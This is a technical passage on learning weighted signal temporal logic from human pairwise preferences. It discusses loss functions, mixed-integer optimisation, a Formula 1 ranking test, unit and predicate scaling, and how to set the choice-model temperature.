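The logistic loss changes much more between −3 and −0.1, where the count stays the same, than between −0.1 and 0.1, where the count changes. Moving one pair from −3 to −0.1 lowers the logistic loss by 2.30, which is enough to offset 22 other pairs slipping from 0.1 to −0.1, since each of those raises it by only 0.10. The count loses those 22 pairs and gains none. This difference also affects how the losses respond to mislabelled answers.

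The surrogate brought little benefit in practice. On the stop-sign data, gradient search from eleven starting points did no better than drawing 1,000 valuations at random and keeping the best, and it was much slower. On the more complicated pedestrian formula, gradient search was too slow to converge. According to the article, neither method guarantees the best possible count.

### Hinge losses and margins

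A hinge loss penalizes a pair unless the preferred trajectory leads by at least a margin m. It equals max(0, m − Δ), where Δ is the lead, so it is zero when Δ ≥ m and increases linearly as Δ falls below m. Support vector machines use the same loss for classification.

A margin helps choose among valuations with the same count. If "A over B" is the only answer and no weight can exceed 1, the gap between the scores is widest at w_d = 2/3 and w_v = 1, where A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.53. Minimizing a hinge loss with a margin of 1 gives these weights, whereas any ratio above 0.8 gives the best count. Without the cap on the weights, scaling them up could produce any margin.

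Hinge losses on robustness are established in work on signal classification. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) describes the margin of a learned formula as the distance from zero to the nearest robustness value among the correctly classified signals. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) learn several formulas at once and give each class a pattern specifying which formulas its signals should satisfy. They penalise robustness values with the wrong sign, and add a squared hinge that is zero only when the true class scores at least a margin μ above every other class.

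Wang and colleagues' method shows that the source of the margin matters. For each formula, they set the margin in the ordinary hinge terms to the smallest correctly signed robustness in the current batch, or to zero if any signal has the wrong sign. They point out that those terms then penalise only wrong signs, so a separate reward is needed to increase the margin.

Their data are class labels rather than human choices. Nobody seems to have fitted weighted STL to human comparisons with a hinge loss on the robustness gap. The closest case is a baseline in the 2024 article, a support vector machine that classified differences between the features of two trajectories.

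The same article does apply a different kind of margin. When drawing weights at random, the researchers wanted the two scores in every pair to differ by more than 5% of the range of scores across all trajectories. This threshold is relative, so rescaling the weights doesn't affect it. Their practical reason for it is that a controller built from well-separated scores should reflect the person's preferences more reliably.

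### Finding the best count exactly

The 2025 paper by Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay returns to the plain count and replaces random search with a mixed-integer linear programme. Such a programme optimises a linear objective under linear constraints, and some of its unknowns must be whole numbers. Yes-or-no unknowns can record which branch supplies each minimum or maximum and whether each pair is in the right order. Solvers can prove that no better solution exists.

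The obstacle is that the weights multiply one another. The margin f of a predicate inside an "and" inside an "eventually" is multiplied by two unknown weights, and deeper formulas produce longer products. Logarithms turn these products into sums. If v = log w, the log of w₁ · w₂ · f is v₁ + v₂ + log f, which is linear in the unknowns because log f is known. The logarithm is increasing, so it preserves minima, maxima and the order of the final scores.

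The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, and even a trajectory that satisfies its formula usually has some negative robustness values. Structural pruning removes them. If an "eventually" has a positive value, at least one time step is positive, so a negative step cannot be the maximum, whatever its weight. If an "and" is violated, its satisfied parts cannot be the minimum. The algorithm starts at the outermost operator and works inwards, deleting every branch whose sign differs from that of the whole formula.

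In the earlier example, "eventually (x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0)", the weighted values at the four time steps were −1.5, 0.3, 6 and 2.4. The formula's score is positive, so pruning deletes the first time step along with its weight. Taking logarithms of the other three values gives about −1.20, 1.79 and 0.88. The third time step still supplies the maximum, and exp(1.79) recovers the score of 6.

For a trajectory that violates the formula, all the remaining values are negative, so the programme uses the logarithms of their absolute values and reverses the comparisons. The weights cannot change a score of zero or the order of two scores with opposite signs, so these cases need no logarithms.

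Karagulle and colleagues prove that pruning and the log-transform leave the best solution unchanged. This is enough for the counting objective, which depends only on the order of the scores. The proof does not carry over to a Bradley–Terry likelihood, which depends on the gaps between scores, because taking logarithms changes those gaps. Maximising the total score of a set of demonstrations also makes the problem nonlinear, because the logarithms must be undone before the scores can be added.

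If the solver runs to completion, the method therefore returns weights that give the highest possible count for that formula and those answers, within the allowed range of weights. That count may still be low, even if the person never makes a mistake. Karagulle and colleagues (2026) give four signals that the formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" can rank in only 7 of the 24 possible orders. A consistent person whose order is one of the other 17 will disagree with the best weights on at least one pair.

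### Ranking Formula 1 results

The largest test in the 2025 paper uses motor races instead of human choices. Karagulle and colleagues learned weights from the finishing orders of the Italian Grand Prix at Monza in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and predicted the order in 2025. They left out 2023 because a false start had shortened that race from 53 laps to 51.

Their formula uses "and" to join requirements on five things: finishing the race, the starting position, the time gap to the car in front, lap times outside safety-car periods, and the length of pit stops. They rescaled each year's signals to run from 0 to 1 and turned each finishing order into all its pairwise comparisons, which gives 190 comparisons for a race with twenty cars.

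The solver started from the best of 10,000 random valuations and ran for up to four hours. For comparison, the researchers drew 1,000 valuations at random and kept the best, and repeated this 1,000 times. They measured accuracy by the share of pairs in the right order. (The formula printed in the paper gives the share in the wrong order, but the reported percentages make sense only the other way round.)

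With cars that did not start or did not finish excluded, the programme ordered 84.97% of the 2025 pairs correctly, and random search averaged 84.8% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With those cars included, the programme ordered 81.05% correctly, and random search averaged 76.6% with a standard deviation of 9.7 points. The first difference is negligible, the second is less than half a standard deviation, and there was only one test race. On this evidence, the programme's advantage over random search on new data is small, although it raised accuracy by up to 5% over its own starting point.

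The four-hour limit also weakens the claim of optimality. According to the paper, a time-limited run does not guarantee the global optimum, and the reported result is the best solution found. The theorems still hold, since they concern the problem given to the solver. The Formula 1 weights are a good solution to that problem, but nobody has shown that they are the best. A solver that stops early can usually give an upper bound on the count, which would show how much room for improvement remained.

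A higher training count can also be misleading. In a revised version of the paper, the researchers tested the formula without one of its subformulas. With non-finishers included, this reduced formula ordered 90.2% of the training pairs correctly but only 64.7% of the test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The full formula has more than 200 weights, because four of its parts each have a weight for every one of the 53 laps. Fitting that many weights to three races could easily lead to overfitting, and the revised version notes that the method requires careful tuning to avoid it.

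The races also provide little evidence about human error, since nobody chose between the cars. The nearest equivalent to a wrong answer is a crash or an engine failure, which can reverse many pairs at once. If the leader of a twenty-car race retires, all 19 of its comparisons may flip, however fast it had been. Neither the constant-error model nor Bradley–Terry accounts for correlated errors like these.

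### How errors depend on the gap

As a noise model, counting assumes the same error rate at every gap. This is reasonable when mistakes have nothing to do with the trajectories, for example when people press the wrong button or the software swaps the left and right clips. It is also more reasonable when researchers remove pairs that look alike, as the 2024 study did. That study selected pairs by the distance between their signals, though, and two clips can look quite different but have almost the same weighted robustness.

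Counting also has the advantage of using only the order of the scores, since a gap of 2 may not mean twice as strong a preference as a gap of 1. If the learned order is right but the gap sizes are wrong, the count is unaffected, while the Bradley–Terry likelihood changes.

Dividing exp(−c × loss) by its sum over the two possible answers turns the smooth surrogate into a proper choice model, which offers a compromise. With ε = 0, the error rate is 50% at a tie and falls to a fixed floor as the gap grows. For c = log 9, the floor is 10%. M sets how quickly the error rate falls. A person who follows this model guesses when the options are nearly equal and still slips occasionally when they are far apart, which seems more realistic than either extreme. However, the model's likelihood differs from the surrogate loss in the 2024 article, so minimising that loss would not fit the model exactly.

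Using a hinge loss assumes that every stated preference reflects a lead of at least m. That fits a questionnaire in which people can skip a pair when they have no clear favourite. If they must always answer, some answers will be random choices between equally good trajectories, and minimising the hinge loss will still adjust the weights to separate them. The loss keeps growing as a pair falls further short of the margin, so it suits people who rarely choose a much worse trajectory by accident.

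## How units and predicate scaling change the predicted choice

The size of the robustness gap depends on the units of the formula's predicates. Changing the units can also flip the gap's sign, which would affect counting as well as the Bradley–Terry model. The sign cannot flip if the change multiplies every predicate by the same factor.

### One factor for all predicates, or for only one

Multiplying every margin in a formula by the same positive number c multiplies every trajectory's score by c, because min(ca, cb) = c · min(a, b) and the same holds for maximums, negation and weights. The order of the trajectories stays the same, but the choice probability changes from σ(Δ) to σ(cΔ). In the running example, c = 10 raises the probability of choosing A from 0.550 to 0.881, and c = 0.1 lowers it to 0.505. Scaling all the margins by c therefore has the same effect on the choice probability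 as multiplying the choice sharpness β by c.

Rescaling a single predicate, by contrast, can reverse the predicted preference. A's smallest margins are 1.5 m and 1.0 m/s, and B's are 0.8 m and 3.0 m/s. If an engineer writes the speed limit as 54 km/h instead of 15 m/s, the rule is the same, but every speed margin becomes 3.6 times as large. A's speed margin is now 3.6, so its distance margin of 1.5 determines its robustness, and A's lead over B grows from 0.2 to 0.7. If the engineer keeps metres per second but measures distance in centimetres, the speed margin determines robustness for both trajectories. B then leads by 2, so the model predicts a preference for B.

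| Distance in | Speed in | r(A) | r(B) | Gap Δ | P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | m/s | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.550 |
| m | km/h | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.668 |
| cm | m/s | 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 0.119 |
| ft | mph | 2.24 | 2.62 | −0.39 | 0.404 |
| cm | cm/s | 100 | 80 | 20 | almost 1 |

All weights in the table are 1, and the figures follow from the definitions, not from measurements of people. An engineer who works in metres and kilometres per hour would predict that the driver prefers A, while one who works in feet and miles per hour would predict B. The last row rescales distances and speeds by the same factor, as any change in the unit of length does. A change in the unit of time would rescale only the speeds.

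The effect of rescaling one predicate also levels off. If we multiply only the distance margins by c, the probability of choosing A peaks at 0.615 when c = 2/3, then falls to 0.5 at c = 1.25 and 0.119 at c = 3.75. For larger c, distance no longer determines either score, so measuring it in millimetres gives the same prediction as measuring it in centimetres.

Changing units can reverse some comparisons but not others. In a formula without negations, raising a margin never lowers the score, so a trajectory whose margins are at least as large as another's for every predicate at every time step scores at least as high in any units. Units also cannot change the sign of a score, for the same reason that positive weights cannot. They affect comparisons in which one trajectory is better on one rule and worse on another, and we learn what a driver cares about from these comparisons.

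An engineer can also rewrite a predicate in a way that no change of units would produce. For a car moving forwards, 225 − v² ≥ 0 allows the same speeds as 15 − v ≥ 0, but switching to it raises A's speed margin from 1 to 29 and B's from 3 to 81. The margins grow by different factors, so no single weight can undo the change.

### The scale problem in falsification

Engineers had already run into this problem in falsification, the search for an input that makes a simulated system break its requirement. A falsification tool tries inputs that lower the robustness until it becomes negative. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) call this the scale problem in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*. Their example is a rule that the car's speed must exceed 20 whenever the engine turns faster than 4000 revolutions per minute. At each moment, the rule's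 robustness is max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20). The first term can run into the thousands and the second only into the tens, so one often hides the other. Counting revolutions per hour worsens the problem by raising the threshold to 240,000.

Zhang and colleagues point out that replacing the maximum and minimum with sums and products doesn't solve the problem, and they doubt that any fixed choice of operators would. Their method avoids combining the values by picking one subformula at a time to try to falsify. It chooses using a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which learns from rewards which option is best. The reward for each pick is the progress made, relative to the robustness values already seen. They report that changing the units has almost no effect on this method.

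A falsifier only needs to find a violation, so it can avoid the problem by working on the rules separately. That doesn't work for a choice model, which must specify how much distance is worth how much speed.

Another approach keeps a single score but rescales it. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives the example of a rule satisfied if a car stays below a speed of 50 for the first ten time units or if its engine exceeds 2700 rpm at any point in the first thirty. The speed margin can range from −70 to 50 and the engine margin from −2700 to 2100. A robustness of 45 from the speed part is close to that part's maximum, but dividing it by 2100, the engine margin's maximum, gives about 0.02. The proposed method scales the value by the range of the part that supplied it, which gives 45/50 = 0.9.

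This makes the final number easier to read, but the raw values still determine which part supplies it. Suppose the largest possible margins in the running example are 8 m and 15 m/s, and we apply the same idea to "and". B's score is then 0.8/8 = 0.1 with distances in metres and 3/15 = 0.2 with distances in centimetres, because changing the unit changes the critical predicate. A minimum returns only one of its inputs, however well we scale them, and *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) adds that masking can persist even after appropriate scaling.

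### An objection from *Logic of Fuzzy Paths*

Bad scaling wastes computing time in falsification, but in a preference model it can make the utility wrong. Grover, Gupta and Křetínský (2026), in *Logic of Fuzzy Paths*, argue on these grounds that robustness is a poor measure of preference. They imagine a robot that must stay at least 2000 mm from a wall while the temperature stays at or above 18 degrees. A score of −20 could mean that the robot is 20 mm too close to the wall or that the room is 20 degrees too cold. Rescaling the predicates would help, but they object that it takes domain knowledge and makes preferences harder to learn from data.

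They also object that preferences are not proportional to margins. In a narrow corridor with 50 cm to spare, straying 10 cm from the usual path may be fine, while straying 40 cm is close to a collision and much more than four times as bad. In a wide corridor, straying 40 cm may bother no one.

Grover and colleagues' alternative describes the desired behaviour as a typical path with a standard deviation at each moment, and measures how many standard deviations a trajectory is from that path. Changing a unit scales the deviation and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the result stays the same. A wider corridor can have a larger standard deviation. But when learned from demonstrations, this measure treats common behaviour as preferred, and drivers often don't want a car that drives as they do. The logic also lacks "and" and "not", and Grover and colleagues suggest checking hard safety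 rules separately in a language such as STL.

The objection about units is decisive against using unweighted robustness as a utility without first justifying each predicate's scale, but it is weaker against weighted robustness.

### What learned weights can absorb

If we switch distances from metres to centimetres and divide the distance weight by 100, every score stays the same. A weighted formula can therefore produce the same rankings in any units if all its weights are free. Fitting the weights to the comparison answers does the rescaling that would otherwise require domain knowledge.

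However, the learning procedure may still depend on the units. Under the uniform draws in the 2024 methods of Karagulle and colleagues, 60% of valuations favour A when distances are in metres. With distances in centimetres, w_v / w_d must be above 80 instead of 0.8, and the share falls to 0.6%. Bayesian updating would then start with a strong prior against A that did not come from any driver's choices, and random search for the best count would have few candidates that rank A first.

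Drawing the weights from a log-uniform distribution makes the prior depend much less on the units, because a change of units only shifts a weight's logarithm. If the weights range from 0.0001 to 1, switching from metres to centimetres still lowers the share of draws that favour A from 52% to 14%.

The objection about proportionality still applies when the weights are learned. A weight is a constant multiplier, so a margin of 40 cm always counts four times as much as a margin of 10 cm. The formula's author can write separate rules for narrow and wide places, each with its own weight, or apply a nonlinear function to the margin before weighting it, but either way the author has to know in advance where the preference changes.

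### Normalising the signals

Min-max normalisation subtracts a signal's smallest value in the data and divides by its range, so the signal runs from 0 to 1. Karagulle and colleagues normalised both the signals and the thresholds for their Formula 1 data, to avoid bias from signals of very different magnitudes. The normalised values have no unit, so converting speeds to kilometres per hour cannot reverse a ranking.

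But the score now depends on which trajectories are in the data. Suppose the distances in a set of clips run from 2 to 12 m and the speeds from 5 to 15 m/s. Both ranges are 10, so A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.08. Adding an unrelated clip of a car that stops increases the speed range to 15. A's speed margin shrinks to 0.067, which is now its score, while B still scores 0.08, so the predicted preference switches from A to B.

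The Formula 1 normalisation used each year's data separately, so the same number of seconds could count for more in one race than in another. This may make sense for ranking cars within a race. For a driver's preferences, fixed ranges taken from the vehicle's physical limits or a separate reference set would keep the scaling from depending on the questionnaire.

Dividing each margin by its own threshold also removes the units. A's margins become 1.5/2 = 0.75 and 1/15 = 0.067, and B's become 0.4 and 0.2. B is then ahead because its smaller margin is 0.2, compared with 0.067 for A. This method assumes that exceeding the minimum distance by 10% is worth as much as staying 10% below the speed limit. Min-max normalisation similarly assumes that equal shares of each range are worth the same. Normalising the margins provides no evidence for either assumption, but people's answers could support or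 refute them.

Normalisation also shrinks the gaps between robustness scores. Before the extra clip, the gap between A and B was 0.02, which gives A a 0.505 probability of being chosen at a choice sharpness of 1. Anyone who normalises the predicates therefore has to set the sharpness again.

### Predicates with a shared meaning

One could define every predicate's robustness in terms of the same quantity instead of rescaling existing margins. Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, use the probability that a predicate will keep its current truth value. They simulate many possible continuations from the car's current state and check the predicate at each future step. If the predicate holds now, its robustness is the share of continuations that satisfy it at each step, averaged over the steps. If it is violated now, its robustness is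 the negative of the average share that violate it. They train a regression model to predict these values fast enough for use in a moving car.

If two cars are both doing 14 m/s, one braking and the other accelerating, the braking car would score better on the speed rule, although ordinary robustness at that moment would be the same for both. The method also works for rules with no obvious margin, such as being in the same lane as another car.

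The last step partly removes this shared meaning. Lin and colleagues rescale each predicate's probabilities to run from 0 to 1, or from −1 to 0 for violations, using that predicate's own smallest and largest values. Suppose the probability of continuing to satisfy the speed rule ranges from 0.6 to 1, and the corresponding probability for the distance rule from 0.2 to 1. A probability of 0.8 then becomes a robustness of 0.5 for speed and 0.75 for distance. Skipping the rescaling would keep the values comparable, but they would still describe how secure a car's compliance is, which may not be what a passenger cares about. Lin and colleagues designed the measure for planning and did not test it on human comparisons.

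A planner can also avoid using a common unit. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, criticise weights for depending heavily on the scenario, being easy to misread and often requiring normalisation. They rank the rules by priority and compare trajectories on the most important rule first, moving to the next rule only if there is a tie. To keep tiny differences from deciding the comparison, they divide each rule's violations into a few severity levels. For example, exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h may fall in the same level, and exceeding it by 10 km/h in a much worse one.

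This method is of limited use here because it assigns no penalty to a satisfied rule. Any two trajectories that obey every rule are therefore tied, and the weighted STL studies asked drivers to compare exactly such pairs. The method could be extended by dividing positive margins into levels too. Halder and colleagues convert the levels into a single number by giving each rule its own block of binary digits. A choice model could use this number as a utility, but the gaps between utilities would reflect how many digits each rule received, not how strongly people preferred one trajectory to another.

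### Equality predicates

If a predicate's best possible value is zero, changing its units or weights cannot raise that value. STL expresses the stop-sign condition v = 0 as v ≥ 0 and −v ≥ 0, and weighting gives min(w₁v, −w₂v), which is never above zero. In the 2024 article, Karagulle and colleagues conclude that learning weights from cars that obey the stop sign is pointless, because they all score zero under any weights. In the Bradley–Terry model, each answer to a comparison between two such cars would have a probability of one half, so the posterior would never change.

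Allowing a small tolerance, such as 0.1 − |v| ≥ 0, still produces ties, because every stopped car has a margin of exactly 0.1 on this predicate, and any two whose other margins are larger get the same score. Giving the predicate a very large weight would remove it from the minimum, and the infinite signal that Karagulle and colleagues substitute for the equality does this directly.

The article's stop-sign formula also requires that the speed is never negative. The margin of "always v ≥ 0" is the car's lowest speed, which is zero for a car that stops. Taken literally, the formula would therefore still give every car that obeys the stop sign a score of at most zero, even with the infinite signal in place. The researchers' code presumably handled this rule differently, because the weights found by random sampling correctly ordered 81% of the training pairs in that scenario, which would be impossible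 if all the scores were tied.

Infinite values also cause problems unless a minimum removes them. A value of +∞ has no effect on a minimum that includes a finite value, but it makes any maximum infinite. Under a rule such as "the car stops or stays 10 m away", every car that stops scores +∞. The gap between two such cars is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, and a car with a finite score has no chance of being chosen over either. The article's pedestrian formula contains an "if", which works like an "or". When no pedestrian is present, the rule's value is +∞ and "always" ignores that time step, as intended. But if no pedestrian ever appeared, every trajectory would score +∞ and no comparison would be possible.

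### A choice model based on ratios

The usual model depends on differences between scores, so multiplying every score by the same factor changes its probabilities. A model based on ratios would give the same probabilities. Nobody seems to have published one for temporal logic, so the following is a construction from the definitions above, not an established method.

For trajectories with positive scores, take β log r as the utility in the Bradley–Terry model instead of r. Then

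P(A over B) = σ(β log r(A) − β log r(B)) = r(A)^β / (r(A)^β + r(B)^β).

The second form follows because exp(β log r) = r^β. If we multiply both scores by c, the factor c^β appears in every term and cancels. Karagulle and colleagues also take logarithms of robustness in their 2025 paper, but only to help the solver, and they don't define choice probabilities from them.

| Units | P(A over B) from the difference | P(A over B) from the ratio, β = 1 |
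|---|---|---|
| m and m/s | 0.550 | 0.556 |
| cm and cm/s | almost 1 | 0.556 |
| m and km/h | 0.668 | 0.652 |
| cm and m/s | 0.119 | 0.250 |

The ratio form corrects only for scaling all predicates by the same factor. Rescaling one predicate can still change which predicate is critical, as the last two rows show. The ratio form also separates choice sharpness from the weights. Doubling the outermost weights has no effect in the ratio form, whereas in the difference model it has the same effect as doubling β.

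The ratio model predicts the same choice probabilities for margins of 1 m and 2 m as for margins of 10 m and 20 m. A passenger might notice the first difference more than the second, which would favour ratios over differences, but might not notice the second at all, which would contradict the ratio model too. The ratio model also predicts more mistakes on easy questions. When one score is ten times the other and β is 1, it predicts that people choose the worse trajectory 9% of the time.

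The ratio form exaggerates small differences near zero. Suppose one car passes the pedestrian at 1 mm more than the required 2 m, and another at 0.01 mm more. If distance is critical, the model gives the first car a probability of 0.99, although no viewer could see the difference and no sensor on a road car could reliably measure it. A score of exactly zero has zero probability of being chosen over a positive score, and two zeros give 0/0, which is undefined. The measure of Lin and colleagues can produce such zeros because it replaces any prediction that has the wrong sign with zero. Adding a small constant δ and using log(r + δ) would prevent the extreme ratios, but δ is in the same units as r, so multiplying all scores by the same factor would again change the predicted probabilities.

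The formula fails more seriously when a trajectory breaks the rules. Trajectory C comes within 1.9 m of the pedestrian and scores −0.1. With β = 1, the formula gives a probability of 1.0/(1.0 − 0.1) = 1.11 for choosing A over C, which is impossible. With β = 2, squaring removes the minus sign, so C would be chosen over a legal pass scoring 0.05 with a probability of 0.8. The formula would then no longer guarantee that a satisfying trajectory is more likely to be chosen than a violating one.

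For two violating trajectories, one can use the sizes of their scores and reverse the ratio, so that the smaller violation is more likely to win. The ratio form gives no probability for a pair with one satisfying and one violating trajectory. As a satisfying trajectory's score approaches zero, its chance against any fixed positive score approaches zero, so continuity would require every violating trajectory to have probability zero against a satisfying one. If even one person preferred a rolling stop, the model would have assigned that answer probability zero. The alternative is to add a separate parameter for how often people choose a violation and estimate it from pairs that include one.

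## Choosing the temperature

Most of the Bradley–Terry examples so far used a choice sharpness β of 1, which is also the value implied by the formula in the 2024 conference paper. With β written out, the probability of choosing A over B under a weight valuation w is

P(A over B | w, β) = σ(β · Δ(w)).

The temperature is 1/β. At a high β, a person almost always picks the trajectory with the higher score, and at β = 0 they pick either one with equal probability. Choosing β is difficult because we can't use people's answers to estimate it separately from the size of the weights.

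### Why answers cannot separate β from the weights

Karagulle and colleagues (2024) prove that multiplying the outermost weights by a positive number α multiplies every score by α. This also multiplies every gap between scores by α, and dividing β by α cancels the change. Weights of (1, 1) with β = 1 therefore give every answer the same probability as weights of (0.1, 0.1) with β = 10. However many answers we collect, we can estimate only the product of β and the scale of the weights.

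The extra factor can also come from the inner weights. Karagulle and colleagues (2026) multiply together all the weights on the path from the outermost operator to a predicate at one time step, and call the product a base weight. Multiplying every base weight by α multiplies the score by α, whichever level of the formula the factor came from. In an "always" around an "and", for example, doubling all the time weights has the same effect as doubling both weights of the "and". Fixing the outermost weights therefore doesn't fix the scale if the inner weights can still grow.

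If we fix β at 1 but don't fix the scale of the weights, their size affects which valuation is most likely. The valuations (1, 1) and (0.1, 0.1) rank all trajectories identically, but their gaps for A and B are 0.2 and 0.02, so they give the answer "A" probabilities of 0.550 and 0.505. After ten such answers, the first valuation is 2.3 times as likely as the second. Larger weights are more likely when the answers are consistent, and smaller weights when they contradict each other. In their conference paper, Karagulle and colleagues warn of an unfair bias towards valuations with larger weights.

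Capping the weights at 1 doesn't solve this. The cap doesn't rule out any ranking, but it does rule out some choice probabilities. In the running example, with β = 1 and no weight above 1, the probability of choosing A over B lies between 0.370 and 0.615 under every valuation, so the model can't represent a driver who would pick A every time.

The problem also arises outside temporal logic. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that scaling the difference between two trajectory segments' scores is mathematically the same as changing a temperature.

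### Ways to fix the scale

One remedy is to fix the size of the weights and estimate β, for example by requiring the largest weight under every operator to be 1, or the weights under every operator to sum to 1. The choice of convention makes no difference if we fit β separately for each valuation, because β can be rescaled to compensate, but it does if all valuations share one β. When the largest weight is 1, the gap between A and B is 0.2 with equal weights and −0.3 with the speed weight halved. When the weights sum to 1, the gaps are 0.1 and −0.2. The second gap is 1.5 times the size of the first under one convention and twice its size under the other, so rescaling a shared β cannot make the two conventions agree.

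We could instead fix β at 1 and let the weights grow freely. A driver with weights of (10, 10) then has the same ranking as one with (1, 1) but answers far more consistently. This is simple, but any penalty on large weights then amounts to assuming that people answer erratically. Fixing β also makes drivers' weights hard to compare, since a larger speed weight may reflect different preferences or only more consistent answers.

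Taking logarithms removes the common factor. In the log-transform that Karagulle and colleagues (2025) use, multiplying all the weights of one operator level by α adds log α to both scores, so the difference between them doesn't change. With log robustness as the utility, the choice model becomes the ratio form, which works only when the scores have the same sign. We would still have to choose β, but its meaning would no longer depend on the size of the weights.

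### Setting the smallest gap

The 2024 conference paper uses a different device. Karagulle and colleagues take the smallest absolute gap over all pairs of trajectories and all sampled valuations, and scale up the outermost weights until this gap is at least a chosen value Δr\*. They then describe the setting by a number u, the highest probability that the model can give to a choice against its own ranking:

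u = σ(−Δr\*), or equivalently Δr\* = log((1 − u)/u).

Every answer then has a probability of at most u or at least 1 − u. The setting used with human participants, u = 0.36, gives Δr\* = 0.58, and no answer has a probability between 0.36 and 0.64.

The value 0.36 applies only to the closest pairs, so mistakes are less common overall in the model than it may suggest. If neighbours in the ranking are at least Δr\* apart, two trajectories k places apart differ by at least k · Δr\*. At u = 0.36, the probability of a choice against the ranking is at most 1% when the trajectories are eight places apart, and about 1 in 10,000 when they are the best and worst of seventeen. The model's average error rate over all 136 pairs is at most 10.3%, so at this setting it cannot describe someone who contradicts their own ranking a fifth of the time, even with the right weights.

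Karagulle and colleagues do not state whether they use one factor for all valuations or a separate factor for each. Their definition of the smallest gap covers all valuations at once, which suggests a single factor. But a single factor cannot remove the bias towards larger weights that they wanted to avoid. For the valuations (1, 1) and (0.1, 0.1), with A and B as the only pair, the smallest gap is 0.02. With u = 0.36, the single factor is about 29, which raises the gaps to 5.8 and 0.58. The answer "A" then has a probability of 0.997 under the first valuation and 0.64 under the second, so observing it raises the probability of the first valuation from 0.5 to 0.61. With separate factors, both gaps become 0.58 and the answer leaves the probability of each valuation at 0.5.

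Giving each valuation its own scaling factor causes a different distortion, because each valuation's closest pair sets the sharpness for all its other pairs. Suppose two valuations both put A ahead of B by 1, but the closest pair differs by 0.5 under the first and by 0.01 under the second. At u = 0.36, A's lead becomes 1.15 under the first and 57.5 under the second. If the driver accidentally answers "B", that answer has a probability of 0.24 under the first valuation and about 1 in 10²⁵ under the second. This one mistake effectively rules out the second valuation, only because two other clips happened to score almost the same under it. Scaling each valuation by its median gap would make it much less sensitive to a single pair.

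Scaling fails on an exact tie under either reading, because zero times any factor is zero. Two clips tie if they have the same closest approach to the pedestrian and that distance determines both scores. Near ties are almost as bad, because raising a gap of 0.0002 to 0.58 takes a factor of nearly 2,900, which makes the answer nearly certain for a pair with a gap of 1. A modeller could leave tied pairs out of the calculation and give them a probability of one half, but then the limits on u would not cover every question.

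### The agreement bound

Scaling the smallest gap also allows Karagulle and colleagues to prove a bound on how far the most likely valuation, w\*, can stray from the valuation that matches the most answers, w̄. After any number of questions, they state, the two give the same answer on at least

1 − log(1 − u)/log(u)

of the questions asked.

The proof compares likelihoods. Suppose w̄ only just matches all L answers, so that each has probability 1 − u and the likelihood of w̄ is (1 − u)^L. Suppose an alternative matches all but N of the answers with near certainty. Each of the N answers it gets wrong has probability at most u, so its likelihood is at most u^N. This can equal or exceed the likelihood of w̄ only if u^N ≥ (1 − u)^L, which limits N to at most L · log(1 − u)/log(u).

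| u | Smallest gap Δr\* | Agreement bound | Wrong answers allowed in 12 | Highest average error rate over 136 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 4 | 7.5% |
| 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 5 | 10.3% |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 6 | 14.7% |
| 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 9 | 29.3% |

The first three columns follow from the paper's formulas, and the last two from applying the definitions to 12 questions and 17 trajectories. The bound is loose at the settings people would want to use. At u = 0.46, it permits a winner that contradicts w̄ on 9 of 12 questions, but in the paper's simulations the winner almost always matched every training answer.

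The proof also assumes that w̄ matches every answer, but the theorem requires only that no other valuation match more of them. The bound can fail when the answers are inconsistent. An example is the formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" with seventeen trajectories whose x values run from 1 to 17 while their y values run from 17 down to 1. Weights of 0.05 on x and 1 on y rank the trajectories by x, and swapping the weights ranks them by y, which reverses the order. These two weightings are the only candidates, scaled so that u = 0.36.

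A driver who ranks by x answers eleven questions about neighbouring trajectories correctly, then makes a mistake when comparing the best with the worst. Ranking by x matches 11 of the 12 answers but gives the mistake a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so the reverse ranking, which matches only the mistake, comes out about 18 times as likely. The two valuations disagree on all twelve questions, although the theorem guarantees agreement on at least 56%. The bound therefore applies to people whose answers some sampled valuation can reproduce in full, the people for whom a noise model is least needed.

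### The simulated test of u

To choose u, Karagulle and colleagues simulated drivers whose true weights were among the sampled valuations and who never made a mistake. Each simulation ran for up to 20 questions and stopped early if one valuation reached a probability of 99%.

At low values of u, the most likely valuation fitted the 20 training answers perfectly but did poorly on the full set of pairs. The researchers explain that a single wrong prediction then practically eliminates a valuation, while the many valuations that reproduce all 20 answers end up almost equally likely. As u rose, agreement on all pairs reached 100%. Between 0.32 and 0.46, the method found the true weights in fewer than 12 questions, and beyond that range it needed more. The researchers therefore kept u within this range, using 0.40 for their other simulations with a fixed u and 0.36 for human participants.

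That explanation is incomplete, because 20 error-free answers could distinguish about a million valuations if each question split the remaining ones in half, however sharp the model was. Having so many valuations left would suggest that the questions at low u were poorly chosen, perhaps because rounding errors spoiled the calculation when the probabilities were extremely close to 0 or 1. The paper has no test that would settle this.

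The larger limitation is that the simulated drivers made no errors. The test showed which settings let the algorithm quickly identify a perfectly consistent driver. It did not measure how often real drivers contradict themselves, so we shouldn't read 0.36 as an estimate of human noise.

### How sharpness changes the learned weights

In the earlier two-candidate example, one answer of "A" raised the probability of equal weights from 0.5 to 0.564. If we multiply all the gaps by ten, they become 2 and −3, and the probabilities of answering "A" become 0.881 and 0.047. The same answer now raises the probability of equal weights to 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.047) = 0.949. Two answers of "A" would raise it past 99%, compared with eighteen before.

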